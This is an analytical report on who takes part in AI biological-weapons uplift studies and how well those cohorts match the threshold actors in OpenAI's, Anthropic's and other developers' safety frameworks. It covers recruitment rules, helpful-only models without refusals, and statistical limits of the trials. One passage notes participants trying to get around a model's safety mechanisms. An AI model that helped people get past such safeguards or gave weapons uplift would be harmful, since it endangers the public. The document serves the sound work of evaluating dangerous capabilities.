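# Who takes part in AI uplift studies, and do they match the actors named in safety frameworks?

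## What do safety frameworks say about the actor, and what does an uplift study test?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on tasks related to causing harm, such as planning the production of a biological weapon. Some participants work with the model, others work without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. AI developers use these studies, along with automated tests and expert opinion, to judge whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Most published studies concern biology, but a few cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons more broadly.

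The standard for that judgement comes from the developer's safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards or release decisions to what a model can do. A framework contains capability thresholds, and the description of a threshold usually includes a person or group, called the threshold actor, such as a novice, an expert or a team with a large budget. Study organisers cannot recruit people who intend to build weapons, so they recruit students, graduates or scientists as stand-ins. How much a developer can learn about its own threshold from the result depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the threshold actor.

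### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes capability thresholds as concrete statements of what an AI system might help someone do, or might do on its own, that could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There are two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented ones. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical must have them during development, and the policy calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards are.

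Whether a capability counts as a risk depends partly on the actor who uses it. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that it could not be brought about at that scale, at that cost or *by that threat actor* with existing tools. A state laboratory can already do much that a lone student cannot, so the same answer from a model may make a net new outcome possible for the student but add little for the laboratory.

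Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds in a table, alongside the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and those it recommends to the whole industry. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for the model Claude Mythos Preview, labels the threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet give specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Whoever designs a study has to decide which participants fit the policy's wording.

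### How the studies work

The simplest uplift study has two groups. The control group works with a stated baseline, usually the internet, and the treatment group has the model. Organisers assign participants at random, so that differences in talent and prior knowledge roughly even out, and then compare the groups' average scores. If the control group averages 4 out of 10 and the treatment group 5.5, the uplift is 1.5 points. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the cohort, the people who met the study's recruitment criteria, but it doesn't make the cohort resemble the threshold actor. If the participants are biology students, the result is an estimate for biology students, and applying it to a different population requires a separate argument.

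OpenAI measures assistance at the High threshold against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A control group that searches the web in 2026 probably has a somewhat better baseline than either company specifies, which would make the measured uplift smaller.

Some studies test the same people with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights with three groups. One group planned without the model, one planned with it, and a crossover group planned without it on the first day and revised the same plans with it on the second. Comparing each person's second plan with their first removes the differences between people. But no group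 revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could come from the extra hours. The researchers partly guard against this by calling an uplift material only if the within-person and between-group comparisons both show a gain that is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

This was a planning trial, in which participants write a plan or protocol, specialists grade it, and nobody carries it out. Gupta and colleagues kept the graders from knowing which plans came from participants who had access to the model. That is good practice, but the grades are still forecasts of whether a step would succeed if the participant attempted it.

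In a wet-lab study, participants do physical laboratory work on harmless stand-in tasks, and researchers observe whether it succeeds instead of forecasting the result. This tests practical skill, which a written plan may not reveal, since a person can describe a procedure correctly and then spoil the sample. The drawback is that wet-lab studies have fewer participants. Three laboratory trials in a list compiled by Gupta and colleagues had 8, 10 and 153 participants, compared with 527 in their own planning trial.

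In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model and judge how much it could help an actor, usually without a control group. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked experts to compare the model's threat-relevant abilities with sources and human experts of differing quality. Such work can reveal a dangerous capability that no one had thought to test for. But it doesn't let researchers calculate a difference between groups, and Gupta and colleagues argue that red teaming alone cannot show whether a model systematically helps a non-expert population. The specialist is also not the actor named in the threshold, so a virologist's judgment that a novice could follow the model's advice is a guess.

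In many of these tests, participants use a helpful-only model, a version without refusals. Anthropic used such a version, taken from an earlier point in training, for both its red teaming and its uplift trials of Mythos Preview. The results measure how much the model can help a person when it does not refuse. That is the right quantity for a capability threshold, but it overstates how much help the same person would get from the product on sale.

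### The wording in force

The table gives the phrases each framework uses for the actor and the date of each text. OpenAI's text is from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, but it still used the High and Critical categories for its models when it announced that month that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The phrases for Google DeepMind and Amazon are excerpts in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of frameworks, and the years come from its reference list. Either company may have changed its wording since.

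Six attributes of an actor bear on recruitment: field knowledge, practical skill, money and equipment, time, number of people, and intent.

| Threshold | Wording on the actor | Date of text | Attributes fixed | Attributes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" | 15 April 2025 | Field knowledge | Practical skill, money and equipment, time, number of people, intent |
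| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; alternatively no actor at all, if a model with tools does the work "without human intervention" | 15 April 2025 | Field knowledge; one person, on a literal reading | Practical skill, money and equipment, time, intent |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | 8 July 2026 | General technical schooling | Knowledge of the particular field, practical skill, money and equipment, time, number of people, intent |
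| Anthropic, CB-2 | "a well-resourced team", for example with "millions of dollars available and support from recent PhD's from top-tier international programs" | 8 July 2026 | Level of training, money, a team instead of one person | Practical skill, time, size of the team, intent |
| Google DeepMind | "medium resourced" (excerpt) | 2024 | Resources | No wording on the other attributes in the excerpt |
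| Amazon | "non-subject matter expert" (excerpt) | 2025 | An upper limit on field knowledge | A lower limit, practical skill, money and equipment, time, number of people, intent |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 describe different actors, though they look alike and people often treat them as the same standard. OpenAI's novice has a *relevant* background, while Anthropic's example is someone with a degree in any science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) subject. A software engineer who last studied biology at school easily fits Anthropic's description but hardly fits OpenAI's. OpenAI also covers chemical and biological threats with a single threshold and uses its biological evaluations as the indicator for both, so in practice "relevant" will tend to mean relevant to biology.

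The surrounding text in the frameworks narrows some of the attributes that the phrases leave open. None of the six phrases mentions intent, but OpenAI describes the risk associated with its High threshold as terror events by non-state actors, which rules out government programmes and supplies a motive. Next to CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individual users and relatively small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, so a "group" in that row is presumably a handful of people.

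OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify whether the novice already has access to a laboratory and sensitive materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that this physical access remains a barrier to misuse, though not an absolute one. Researchers could therefore claim to test the threshold whether they gave every participant a working laboratory or only a laptop.

The frameworks also differ on how many of the named people must succeed. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Amazon's framework requires that a non-expert be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Gupta and colleagues find no equivalent requirement for CBRN weapons in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind frameworks. A study with 35 to 49 people in each group, like Amazon's,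 has almost no chance of detecting help that works for only one novice in ten thousand.

According to the same paper, safety frameworks largely require the users in an uplift study to be non-experts. This is true of OpenAI's High level, CB-1 and Amazon's threshold, but not of OpenAI's Critical level or CB-2. The actors in those two are experts or are backed by experts, so a study of non-experts cannot test either one.

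Anthropic has also changed its description of the CB-2 actor. An earlier version of its policy described a team that has the skills of entry-level PhD biologists and comes close to a state-backed weapons programme. In April 2026 the policy gave the example of moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic observed that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such teams "significant help" just by making them more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the wording, and according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), it did so on 26 May to match the threat it had in mind more closely.

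In the new text, the CB-2 team has money and recent PhDs but no world-leading specialist. With only the best AI models of 2023, it would have had to recruit one of a few hundred of these specialists, and the question is whether the model can take that specialist's place. A cohort that includes such a specialist therefore no longer matches the CB-2 team. The CB-1 actor has changed less. The October 2024 text, reproduced in the policy archive ETO AGORA as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, already refers to "basic technical backgrounds" and gives an undergraduate degree as its example. The scope of CB-1 has narrowed from all CBRN weapons to chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe.

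### From phrase to entry rule

If a developer wants to run a biology study of people with a "basic technical background", the study's designer has to turn that phrase into rules for deciding which applicants to accept.

The designer of an uplift study first chooses which attributes to recruit for. The framework's phrase loosely covers knowledge but not practical skill. The designer can perhaps ignore laboratory experience in a planning trial, since nobody handles equipment. In a wet-lab study it could matter more than any other attribute, and someone with a biology degree and two summers at a bench may be a very different participant from someone with the same degree and no bench work. None of the phrases in the table covers experience with language models, though it plainly affects how much a person gets out of a model. Gupta and colleagues asked applicants about this experience and tried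 to spread each level of it evenly across the three groups. That keeps the comparison fair but doesn't settle how much experience with models the framework's actor would have.

Participants need some minimum level of training because people with no technical education may be unable to act on good instructions. A study full of such people could find no uplift for reasons that have little to do with the model. Anthropic's example suggests a completed degree, but it follows an "e.g.", so a degree could be the bottom, middle or top of the intended range. Someone who left university after two years of biochemistry has a basic technical background in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The Amazon study required at least one completed college-level course in the field for its chemical and biological groups.

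The ceiling on participants' training depends on how one reads "basic". A doctorate in microbiology is clearly too much, but someone with a doctorate in computer science may know less biology than a first-year student, so a sensible ceiling probably limits training in the relevant field more strictly than training in other fields. Designers will set the ceiling in different places. Amazon's study excluded people with a completed degree in the field, so a biology graduate, who closely fits Anthropic's description of its threshold actor, could not have joined the biological groups. This was not an error, because Amazon was testing its own wording, but it means that a result from one company's cohort cannot simply be applied to another company's threshold.

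Researchers then have to check that applicants have the background they claim. A survey is cheap but relies on applicants' memory and honesty. Transcripts show what a person studied, possibly many years ago. A short knowledge test shows what they know today, which is more relevant to the task, but it can also admit a self-taught enthusiast with no formal background. The choice between transcripts and a test depends on whether the designer defines "background" as schooling or as knowledge, and the two methods would produce different cohorts from the same applicants. Gupta and colleagues used a survey, then manually vetted everyone who registered.

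The remaining attributes have to come from the scenario, the written situation that participants receive. Nobody can responsibly recruit for intent, so participants are asked to plan as a character who has a motive. Money is usually also part of the scenario, as a budget on paper. Time is only partly simulated, since the character may have months while the participant has an afternoon. Participants, and graders in a planning trial, have to imagine the attributes that the scenario supplies. A budget on paper lets participants include a purchase in their plan, but they don't learn from it what goes wrong when the delivery arrives.

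Two careful designers could follow all of these steps and still disagree about an applicant. Suppose a chemistry graduate applies to the biology study. A designer working from CB-1 would admit her because she has an undergraduate STEM degree, which is all the policy requires. A designer working from OpenAI's High threshold would have to decide whether chemistry is relevant to biology, and there are decent arguments on each side. She has never studied microbiology, so she is a novice in the ordinary sense. But she has also spent hundreds of hours measuring, mixing, keeping records and troubleshooting failed procedures. Some of that experience carries over, so in a wet-lab study she may outperform a biology graduate who has done only computational work. The designer could exclude her, admit her, or admit her and report the results for chemists separately. The last option is the most informative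 if the study has enough chemists for a meaningful average.

The same disagreement arises over the laboratory technician without a degree, and over whether "individuals or groups" means a study should test people working alone, in teams, or some of each.

### When does a cohort match the actor?

A study's cohort must meet three conditions to match the actor in a safety framework. It must include the people the framework names, across roughly their actual range. It must exclude everyone else, especially people already skilled enough not to need the model's help. Its participants must also have the money, equipment, time and colleagues that the framework gives the actor, or a credible substitute. A cohort can do well on one condition and badly on another, and each has a different remedy. Wider recruitment improves inclusion, stricter vetting improves exclusion, and a longer or better equipped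 study brings participants' resources closer to the actor's.

A study might recruit recent biology graduates from one selective university and have them work alone for six hours with an imaginary budget. Under CB-1, this cohort passes the exclusion test because nobody in it has advanced training. It only partly passes the inclusion test because it has no engineers, chemists, groups or people who graduated long ago. It technically cannot fail the resources test because CB-1 specifies no resources, but the result still depends on the organisers' choice of six hours. Under CB-2, the same cohort fails all three tests because it has no recent PhDs, consists entirely of people the threshold does not name, and lacks both the team and the millions of dollars.

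## Whom did OpenAI recruit for its 2024 biology study?

For a biology study published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives the design and results (LLM stands for large language model). To OpenAI's knowledge, it was the largest test with human participants to date of how AI affects access to information about biological threats. The study used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems. The recruitment is still instructive because OpenAI's entry rule for the less trained group closely resembles a phrase in its safety framework, but the people who joined matched that phrase poorly.

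### Cohorts and tasks

The experts all had a PhD and professional wet-lab experience. OpenAI calls the other cohort "student-level participants". It randomly assigned half of each cohort to a control group with only the internet and half to a treatment group that also had GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. People in the control groups could use search engines, databases and articles, but OpenAI warned them that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features built into search engines.

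Every participant was a US citizen or permanent resident, passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. These requirements narrowed the pool of possible recruits regardless of skill. Participants also took training on sensitive research, confidentiality and how to get good answers from a language model. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour.

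Participants planned on paper and did no lab work. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of what OpenAI calls the biological threat creation process. Each participant worked alone and attempted all five in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, so the time limit was not much of a constraint. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Walsh describes the experiment as using just one threat scenario, which seems inconsistent with this design.

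A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation (whether it contained a new approach). A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The human graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

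### Results

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rule | Biology PhD and professional wet-lab experience | At least one university-level biology course |
| Model in the treatment group | GPT-4 without refusals | Standard GPT-4 |
| Supervision | In person at a secure site, phones confiscated | Live supervision |
| Daily users of language models | Very few | About half |
| Median time for all tasks | 3.03 hours | 3.16 hours |
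| Accuracy gain with GPT-4 | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness gain with GPT-4 | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

Innovation scores were low throughout, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time or made the tasks feel easier. OpenAI also cautioned that some of the gain in completeness could reflect longer answers, since language models tend to write at length, while a person searching the web may find a detail but leave it out.

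None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. It compared the groups separately for each measure, task and cohort, and with so many comparisons, a few would probably look significant by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against this by dividing the usual cut-off by the number of comparisons. If five measures, five tasks and two cohorts count as 50 comparisons, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

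OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction, though it doesn't specify for which cohort. According to Walsh, critics objected mainly to the correction. Their objection is reasonable, because total accuracy is an obvious choice for the main measure of such a study, and a main measure chosen in advance needs no correction for all the others. OpenAI observes that significance tests mostly guard against false alarms, whereas missing a danger could be much worse when the purpose is to detect risk.

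The groups were also small, with 25 people in each. By the standard formula, a study of that size that tests only for improvement, as OpenAI's did, has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations at the 0.05 cut-off, or about 1.1 at the corrected cut-off of 0.001. Both are large effects. Moderate help from GPT-4 would usually not have reached significance at the corrected cut-off, so the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

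OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. More people did so with the model than without it on almost every task, though again not significantly more. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

### The beta framework

OpenAI's safety framework at that time was its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, which set four risk levels for CBRN threats. At Medium, a model gives significant help in creating a known threat to "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields". At High, it gives such help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an "introductory undergraduate biology course". At Critical, it helps "anyone" create a known threat. High and Critical could also apply to a model that enabled an expert to develop a novel threat.

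To turn "basic training" into a recruitment criterion for students, OpenAI closely followed the example its framework already gave at High. Both require at least one university biology course, and the student rule only leaves out the word "introductory".

The rule for recruiting experts matches the Medium level less closely. A plant geneticist with a doctorate and years of lab experience would satisfy the published rule, but it is debatable whether plant genetics is a "CBRN-related" field. The experts' results are evidence only about Medium. The two higher levels also mention experts, but in connection with novel threats, and OpenAI did not test help with those. Because every participant had studied some biology, the study provides no evidence about the "anyone" in the Critical level.

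The beta framework includes a sample scorecard, with invented results, showing how OpenAI might report its evaluations. Two of the sample evaluations are almost the same as the experiment OpenAI published six weeks later. Participants write instructions using a search engine, with or without GPT, and they are professionals with PhDs in one evaluation and undergraduates in the other. Both evaluations measure accuracy, completeness and innovation, the same three qualities that Gryphon graded in the real study.

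The sample is stricter about participants than the study was. It calls for both groups to have training in genetics, virology or microbiology, and it describes the less trained group as undergraduates. The study's published rule for students accepts any university biology course and doesn't require them to be undergraduates. Someone whose only course was in ecology would have been eligible for the study but not for the evaluation in the sample.

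No source shows that OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework first and then recruited participants to fit it. OpenAI gives no recruitment dates. It introduces the study with the words "Following our recently shared Preparedness Framework", which could mean that the work came after the framework or only that it was in line with it.

The only dated evidence of the study's timing comes from Rocco Casagrande, one of its co-authors. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, he told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to measure how much language models could help a malicious actor (Casagrande, 2023). He did not mention the OpenAI study. This suggests that it was unfinished in early December, though recruitment may already have begun.

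OpenAI and Gryphon seem more likely to have planned the study while OpenAI was still drafting the framework than after its release. The results came out 44 days after the framework. It is possible to find and vet 100 people, supervise their sessions, grade 500 answers and write up the findings in that time, but they would have had to do it over the winter holidays. If they did plan the two together, that would explain the similar wording. It would also make it slightly misleading to call the student rule an interpretation of the High threshold, since the threshold's example could equally have come from the study's plan.

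### Why one biology course was not enough

The published rule for students sets a minimum level of biology training but no maximum. It requires at least one university biology course, so it would admit a first-year student, a biology graduate or someone close to finishing a master's degree in microbiology. Which of them end up in the cohort depends on where the organisers recruit and who responds.

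OpenAI later found that the student cohort "skewed more educated and experienced than we initially expected". Its median age was 25, so half of the students were at least that old, which is above the usual age of an American undergraduate. Their ages and OpenAI's remark together suggest that many had finished a first degree. Age alone doesn't prove advanced training, since some people return to university late or take a single course and then work elsewhere.

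The framework's phrase is ambiguous in the same way, because "anyone with basic training" could include people with more than basic training. But the level below High covers experts, and OpenAI's stated reason for the High level is that helping people with basic training would greatly widen access to these weapons. That reason concerns people who have little training and would struggle without the model. Results from a group of mostly graduates could be misleading about them, even if every participant satisfied the rule.

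OpenAI attributed the problem to its sourcing process and said it was exploring a different strategy for the next version. It rightly declined to draw strong conclusions about how much students in general would gain, or to compare the student cohort with the experts. A simple remedy would have been to exclude people with completed biology degrees or limit the number of places for graduates. Even a table of participants' degrees would have helped readers judge how far the cohort was from an undergraduate one.

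Some later accounts omit the caveat. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* describes the cohort as "50 undergraduates", and the table of studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also lists 50 undergraduates. OpenAI never used that label. Anyone reading only these summaries would assume the study tested almost exactly the people in the framework's example.

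It is hard to know whether the students' extra education raised or lowered their gain of 0.25 points, so complete beginners might have gained more or less. Better educated students need the model's help less, which would reduce their gain. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

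In the study's scoring, a participant who missed a preliminary step received no accuracy points for later steps that depended on it. Walsh criticises this rule because a person who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Less trained people are probably more likely to make such a mistake, and their score then excludes any help the model gave them with the later steps. The rule makes some sense if failure at an early step would end a real attempt, but it means that a small gain in students' scores could hide considerable help with individual steps.

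### Different models for the two cohorts

Accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. The two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4, so this difference doesn't show that the model was more useful to people who already knew a lot of biology.

The experts had a helpful-only version of GPT-4, which OpenAI calls "research-only". OpenAI considered it too sensitive to give to anyone but the vetted experts, who worked at a secure site while supervisors watched their screens. The students had the standard GPT-4, which refuses some requests.

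The gap between the cohorts therefore has at least two possible causes. Write U(students, standard) for the accuracy gain that students get from the standard model, and likewise for the other combinations. OpenAI measured U(experts, helpful-only) = 0.88 and U(students, standard) = 0.25. The difference of 0.63 is the sum of two parts:

0.63 = [U(experts, helpful-only) − U(students, helpful-only)] + [U(students, helpful-only) − U(students, standard)]

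The first bracket is the effect of expertise when both cohorts use the same model. The second is how much less students gain by using the standard version. Both contain U(students, helpful-only), which OpenAI didn't measure because no students used that model. If students would have gained 0.70 points with the helpful-only model, expertise accounts for 0.18 of the gap and the model for 0.45. If they would have gained 0.30, expertise accounts for 0.58 and the model for 0.05. We can't tell from the data which case is true. Part of the gap may also be chance, because it combines the sampling errors of two gains, neither of which was statistically significant.

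There is some evidence that the standard model held students back. OpenAI noticed that people using it spent significant time trying to get around its safety mechanisms. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert conversations. A second count, which used GPT-4 to classify the responses, found a smaller gap, with 28 problem responses among students and 17 among experts. Both counts include some technical errors. In the conversations that OpenAI examined, the helpful-only model also gave longer lists and more figures than the standard model, and it cited sources more readily, including some it had made up.

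The cohorts also differed in their experience with language models, which could have affected their gains. About half of the students used the models every day, while very few of the experts did, which should have favoured the students. OpenAI found no effect of prior experience on accuracy, though its samples were too small to rule one out. Walsh describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which a team with a lot of language-model experience scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. This is only weak evidence that such experience matters, because it comes from a single team whose members were also good at reading the technical literature on language models.

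Differences in supervision could also have affected the results. OpenAI reports that supervisors in the room watched the experts' screens for rule-breaking, but it describes no equivalent check for students. There is no evidence that any students in the control group secretly used a chatbot, but if a few had, their scores would have risen and the measured gain from GPT-4 would have shrunk.

The comparison within each cohort is still valid. The 0.88 points are a fair but imprecise estimate of how much the helpful-only model raised those experts' scores, and the 0.25 points are a similar estimate of how much the standard model raised those students' scores.

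In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI distinguished a model's risk before safeguards from the risk that remained afterwards, and it planned to measure the former on versions with no safeguards. Only the experts used a model close to this description, so the students' results are evidence about the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI had no measurement of how much an unrestricted GPT-4 could help people with basic training, even though its High level described that capability.

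### From one course to "novice"

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework's wording from "basic training in a relevant field" to the current "novice" with a "basic relevant technical background". Most people who fit one description fit the other, but the new wording no longer gives a biology course as an example, so study designers can no longer copy the minimum qualification from the framework.

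The change matters for people with little formal training in biology. Someone who took one biology course to meet a degree requirement and then went into marketing would have satisfied the 2024 student rule, but it is a stretch to say they have a technical background. A laboratory technician who learned on the job and never went to university has a relevant technical background in the ordinary sense, but the student rule would have excluded them. The 2024 criterion is still a plausible reading of "novice", though it includes some people who don't fit the new phrase and excludes others who do. It would also be odd to call the older and better educated members of the 2024 cohort novices.

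OpenAI's later post on biology uses a third description, "people with minimal expertise", for those a model might help to recreate known threats. Taken literally, the phrase could include people with no biology training, and the 2024 study recruited no such people.

OpenAI ran at least one more test with human participants. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes a study in which "experts and novices" answered questions about the same five stages, again written with Gryphon. OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a helpful-only GPT-4o. If all three groups included novices, as the description implies, this design would measure how much a helpful-only model helps less trained people, which the January study did not measure.

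The new test was probably not the improved version of the January study that OpenAI had promised. The system card cites that study but doesn't present the test as its next iteration. OpenAI had said that it would recruit students differently, use the first results to decide how many participants it needed, and study participants in groups as well as individually. The card doesn't report any of these changes. It charts the pass rates, but its text gives no entry requirements, ages or cohort sizes, so a reader can't tell whether the "novices" were beginners or another group of well-educated 25-year-olds.

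An online commentary, *GPT-4o system card*, calls the boost in the chart clear but says it is still puzzling that novices score about as well as experts. The model may have made up for the novices' lack of knowledge, or the questions may have depended more on searching than on expertise. The novices may also have been more skilled than the word "novice" suggests, as the students in the January study were. Access to GPT-4 had already brought those students up to the level of unaided experts on two of the five tasks. Without the entry rules for the GPT-4o study, readers cannot choose between these explanations.

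By August 2025, OpenAI was also running a version of this evaluation without participants, in which models answered long questions about the five stages and another model graded the answers (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). This test costs little and exposes nobody to dangerous information, but it has no participants to compare with the threshold actor. In January 2024, OpenAI had argued that measuring access to information properly required human participants, because people adapt their questions, correct the model's mistakes and follow up on its answers. How well they do this probably depends on what they already know, which an automated test doesn't measure.

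OpenAI also contributed to a wet-lab study that Los Alamos National Laboratory designed and ran with ten of its own employees. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They thank Tejal Patwardhan, the first author listed on the January 2024 study, for technical assistance, and OpenAI provided access to the model. Participants had to have no wet-lab experience, whereas OpenAI's rule for students in its own study set only a minimum level of coursework.

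## Who stood for a person with a "basic technical background" in Anthropic's trials?

In the trial that helped lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025, contractors from two outside firms stood for a person with a "basic technical background". Anthropic did not disclose their education. Its later virology trials used PhD-level biologists. In 2026 it began to count such a trial as evidence about CB-1, although the example given in CB-1 is someone with an undergraduate degree. OpenAI published an entry rule for the students in its 2024 study, but Anthropic's accounts of the trials below contain none, so readers have to infer who took part from a few words in each system card.

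Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic described the ASL-3 actor in the same words it now uses for CB-1, so a trial for either calls for the same kind of participant. ASL-4 concerned substantial help for state programmes with moderate resources.

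| Trial | Number of people | Source | Education | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pilot, 2024 | 8 in total | No details | No details | No details |
| Planning trial, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Contractors from Sepal AI and Mercor | "Novices", no further details | No details |
| Virology trial, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 10 with the model, 11 without | No details | "PhD-level experts" | No details |
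| Virology trial, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 with the model | No details | "PhD-level experts" | No details |
| Virology trial, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 with the model, 6 without | No details | "PhD-level biologists" with no bioweapons or defence expertise | No details |

### The earliest trials

A second-hand list describes the participants in a trial of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, as 30 experts. That label may be wrong, since similar lists have mislabelled OpenAI's student cohort. If it is accurate, the participants had far more training than the ASL-3 actor.

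Anthropic also ran a small wet-lab pilot in 2024, which it described in a post on its website, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but noticed that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without a model. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, may hold people back less than many have suggested.

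That reading depends on who the eight people were, and the post doesn't describe them. Their success would be surprising if they had never worked in a laboratory, but if half of them had taken a biology degree with practical classes, it would show only that trained people can follow basic procedures. Anthropic made only modest claims for the pilot, acknowledging that the evidence for and against uplift was weak. By then it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study of non-experts.

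Anthropic ran a planning trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of the Claude 4 models. The May 2025 card gives the result, an uplift of 1.53 times under a rubric that the consultancy Deloitte had since updated, but doesn't describe the participants. It calls the participants in the next trial "external", which weakly suggests that Anthropic's own staff took part in the earlier one. Staff of an AI company would be odd stand-ins for the threshold actor because, although many have a STEM degree as in the threshold's example, they know far better than most people how to get good answers from a language model.

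### The contractors and the ASL-3 decision

In the May 2025 trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan by which a hypothetical adversary could acquire a biological weapon. There were three groups of 8 to 10 people, or roughly 24 to 30 in total. All three had basic internet resources, and two also had a helpful-only model, either Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about which to use. Deloitte graded the plans.

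Anthropic recruited the participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply contractors to AI companies. It called them "novices" in its summary of the results but didn't report their degrees, subjects, ages or laboratory experience. A 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also lists only the two firms under "Participants". A contracting firm might supply a history graduate or a virologist, so the firms' names are weak evidence of the participants' backgrounds. Anthropic presumably vetted these people before giving them a model without safeguards, since it later called people with such access "trusted parties", but it didn't describe the checks.

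The May 2025 card defines "novices" in its account of a different test. For a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, Anthropic compared its models with people who had answered the questions in summer 2024. Novices had STEM degrees, intermediates had degrees in the relevant field, and experts had PhDs in it. If "novices" meant the same in the planning trial, the contractors matched the ASL-3 actor fairly well, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

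The control group averaged 25% on Deloitte's rubric, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic expressed uplift as the ratio of each group's score to the control group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It compared these ratios with thresholds from its own threat analysis. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk.

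Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless considered 2.53 close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out ASL-3. The uncertainty in the control group's average supports this caution. If that average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 2.8. The 2.5-point difference is well within the margin of 13 points that Anthropic reports on either side of the control average.

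The participants' education also affects this ratio. People with more biology training will usually score higher with only the internet, which lowers the ratio unless their scores with the model rise in the same proportion. A better educated cohort that averaged 35% without the model and 70% with it would show an uplift of only 2 times. That is well below Anthropic's lower threshold, even though both groups would have written better, and so more worrying, plans than the contractors did.

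The ratio could not have reached the upper line of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score in the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of 4. The card doesn't define "raw uplift". If it means the difference between the two groups, 0.8 was also impossible, since the largest possible difference was 0.75, but 0.8 would be attainable if the term refers to the assisted group's own score. The trial was much better suited to showing that a model was below the threshold than above it.

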